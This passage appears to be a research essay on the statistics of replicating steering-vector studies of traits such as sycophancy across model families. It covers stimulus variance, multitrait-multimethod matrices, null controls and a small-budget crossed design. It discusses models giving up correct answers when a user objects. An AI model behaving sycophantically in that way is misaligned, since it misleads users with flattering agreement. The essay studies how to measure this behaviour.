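In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake he called the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers would test people on a few nouns and verbs, account statistically for differences between people but not between words, and draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*), the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2020) argues that psychologists still make this mistake with stimuli, tasks and research sites, and that many of their general conclusions therefore have little connection to their statistics.

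In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) measured how much ignoring differences between stimuli exaggerates brain imaging results. They reanalyzed data from 111 people who had viewed the same 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala responded more to faces than to shapes, and the ratio of the effect to its uncertainty was 26. When the analysis allowed for differences between individual faces and shapes, the ratio fell to 2.8. For the comparison between angry and fearful faces, it fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference. Their simulations showed that the exaggeration grows with the number of participants and shrinks with the number of stimuli.

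If we put models in place of participants and prompts in place of faces, this describes cross-family replication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effect of steering has a variance of 4 between models and 9 between prompt sources, where a source is a writer working from its own definition. Ignoring interactions and noise, the average effect in a study has this error variance:

error variance = 4 / (number of models) + 9 / (number of sources)

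| Design | Pipeline runs | Error variance | Error variance if researchers count only the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 1 source | 5 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 models, 1 source | 10 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 models, 3 sources | 15 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Doubling the number of models barely reduces the error, while going from one source to three removes more than half of it. Suppose the average effect is 5 points. With five models and one source, researchers who count only the models would calculate a standard error of about 0.9 (the square root of 0.8) and report an effect 5.6 times as large. The correct ratio is 1.6, which is compatible with no effect. With ten models, the reported ratio rises to 7.9, but the correct ratio is still 1.6. An interaction between model and source would add to the error, but it would not change the pattern much because it shrinks as the number of models multiplied by the number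 of sources grows.

Another option is to give each of the five models a different source. The error variance is then (4 + 9)/5, or 2.6, which is lower than in the 15-run design with a third as many runs. Similarly, in studies of people, Westfall and colleagues found that accounting for differences between stimuli weakened the results by 45% for a task where nearly everyone heard the same six stories, but by only 4% for arithmetic problems drawn from a set of over 7,000. With one source per model, though, researchers can't tell whether a failure in Llama came from the model or its prompts. This design is therefore better for testing whether trait directions work in general than for finding where any differences come from, which calls for a crossed design.

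### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

An average effect does not show whether different pipelines have found the same trait. To test this, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting the correlations in a table called the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. For trait directions, researchers could project the same few hundred ordinary conversations onto every direction in one model and correlate the scores. The numbers here are invented. Pipelines A and B have different writers, definitions and judges, and "warmth" means friendliness without agreement.

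| | Sycophancy, A | Warmth, A | Sycophancy, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, A | 0.45 | | |
| Sycophancy, B | 0.60 | 0.25 | |
| Warmth, B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The correlations between two measures of the same trait are 0.60 for sycophancy and 0.55 for warmth. They meet three criteria:

- They are clearly above zero.
- They are higher than the correlations between different traits in different pipelines (0.25 and 0.20).
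- They are higher than the correlations between different traits in the same pipeline (0.45 and 0.40).

If the 0.45 were 0.70, the last criterion would fail. Pipeline A's sycophancy direction would then have more in common with A's warmth direction than with B's sycophancy direction. This could happen if A's writer put the same cheerful tone into both sets of prompts.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these criteria to 56 AI benchmarks. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied the criteria to language models playing a particular person. They gave four models descriptions of 75 fictional characters and public figures, and measured six traits in three ways: a questionnaire, a choice between actions with preset scores, and free-form answers that another language model graded.

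The first criterion, a significant correlation between two methods, held in 99% of the 360 tests, so meeting it was little evidence that the methods had isolated a trait. The second held in 79% and the third in 71%, and all three held in 68%. The failures were concentrated in certain traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met every criterion in every test, while creative imagination met the third in only 18%. Two further datasets, with personas built from real users' chats, had overall pass rates of 75% and 63% and a similar pattern across traits.

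Zhang and colleagues caution that one model produced all three measurements of each persona, so its tendencies could account for some of the agreement. Using one model for every measurement is less of a problem for trait directions, where the model is the object of study, but the pipelines must not share the definition, the writer or the judge.

For cross-family replication, researchers would build one matrix per family. Replication would then mean that independent pipelines agree on each trait within Qwen, within Llama and within Gemma.

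### Null tests

A null test repeats an experiment with the supposed cause removed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on how models explain their own answers, puts its null directions through the same procedure as the real ones, so any effect they have must come from the procedure. For trait directions, four null tests rule out progressively more alternative explanations.

| Null | What it shares with the real test | Explanation it can rule out |
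|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Layer and size of the push | Any push of this size would have the effect |
| Shuffled labels | The same responses and averaging | The averaging gives a working direction whichever responses count as the trait |
| Another trait's direction | A full run of the pipeline on a real trait | Any instructed change of character would have the effect |
| An invented trait | A full run of the pipeline on a made-up trait | The pipeline approves anything that a writer can describe |

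Good steering directions easily outperform the weaker null controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with three controls: random directions, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions produced an average gain of 0.124, while the gains from all three controls were near zero. But a sycophancy direction that captured only gushing praise would also outperform all three.

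Shuffling labels can also produce a "null" direction that matches the real one. Suppose four pairs of responses each differ by exactly (3, 4). If researchers swap the labels of one pair, the average difference becomes (1.5, 2), and rescaling it to the original length gives back (3, 4). *SteerCheck* (2026) warns of this problem and measures how closely shuffled directions stay aligned with the real one. It also tests random directions drawn from the eight main axes along which activations vary, which is a harder test than drawing them from the whole space.

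A direction for another trait controls for gushing better than a random direction does. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out that only the competing direction controls for everything that two sets of instructions have in common. As its title indicates, the effects of directions for rival ethical frameworks could not be told apart. Suppose a model abandons 15 more correct answers in every hundred when steered toward sycophancy, 12 more when steered toward warmth, and 1 more when steered in a random direction. The effect of steering toward sycophancy is 14 points larger than that of the random direction, but only 3 of those points are specific to sycophancy. The comparison can also exaggerate a direction's effect. If the competing trait were stubbornness, its direction would reduce the number of abandoned answers, widening the gap for reasons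 unrelated to sycophancy.

Testing invented traits would show how often an artifact passes the usual test, which is the number that matters most for the charge of circularity. Researchers could define a "velmic" person as someone who admires bridges, writes in short sentences and rounds numbers up. Nothing connects these habits, so no model should have a velmic trait. A prompt writer could still produce velmic instructions, the models would follow them, and steering would probably raise the judge's velmic scores. If 18 of 20 such traits passed, the pass rate for artifacts would be about 90%, and replications in five families would add almost no evidence that a trait is real. If none of the 20 passed, the rate would probably be below 14%.

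Models do represent bridges and short sentences, so a velmic direction could reflect something real in them. Leaving one habit out of the prompts would test whether the habits form a single trait. If the prompts mention only bridges and short sentences, steering should not make the model round numbers up. For a real trait, we would expect the omitted behavior to appear. For example, a direction from prompts about flattery should also make the model give in when a user disputes a fact, if the two belong to one trait in that model.

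### A version for one GPU

A small team could not run all 405 combinations, but it could cross three models with three complete pipelines. The models could be Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which Kocielnik and colleagues have already steered. Each pipeline would have its own definitions, prompt writer and filtering judge. Language models from two developers would each write one set of prompts, and people would write the third without a model's help. As in Contreras's study, no judge should rate its own developer's models.

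If the team changed the definition, writer and judge together, it could not tell which of them caused a disagreement, but agreement would be harder to attribute to any of them.

Each pipeline would extract directions for sycophancy, warmth and one invented trait in each model, 27 directions in all. The team would fix the layers and steering strength in advance, so that no judge's scores influenced the choice. It would then measure a behavior that none of the prompts mention. The model sees a multiple-choice question, its own correct answer and a user who objects without giving a reason. The score comes from the model's probabilities for its next token:

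score = log P(switches to another answer) − log P(keeps the correct answer)

Because this test needs no judge and no generated text, the team could also test eight random and eight shuffled-label directions per model with little extra compute. The team would also run the pipeline's usual judged test for comparison.

Most of the computing cost is in generating text. If each of the 27 directions needs 200 responses for extraction and 60 for the judged test, at about 300 tokens each, the total is 2.1 million tokens. Zeng and colleagues generated about 187,000 tokens per trait for Qwen3-8B in 9.6 hours on one H100, a data-center GPU. At that speed the study would take about 108 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $325, plus a small amount for the language models that write and judge. Generating many responses at once would probably make it much faster. Trying every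 layer and strength, as Zeng and colleagues did, would take 3 to 13 hours per direction, or 81 to 340 hours in total. Writing the prompts by hand would probably take up the most of people's time.

Three pipelines are too few to estimate how much pipelines vary. If the variance between the three came out at 9, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.4 to 356. The team should therefore publish in advance which results would count for and against circularity, rather than report variances. The cutoffs here are suggestions.

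| Test | Would count for circularity | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores for the invented trait | Rise about as much as the scores for sycophancy | Rise no more than with shuffled labels |
| Matrix for sycophancy and warmth (18 tests) | The third criterion fails in most tests | All three criteria hold in at least 15 tests |
| Abandoning correct answers (9 combinations of model and pipeline) | Sycophancy directions do no better than warmth directions, or only one pipeline's directions work | Sycophancy directions beat every null in at least 8 combinations |

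The rows could support different conclusions. The invented trait might pass the judged test while the sycophancy directions from all three pipelines also made all three models give in more often. The usual replications would then provide almost no evidence, even though their conclusion about sycophancy would be right. If the directions from every pipeline worked in Qwen and none worked in Llama, that would also count against circularity, because the result would depend on the model and not on who wrote the prompts.
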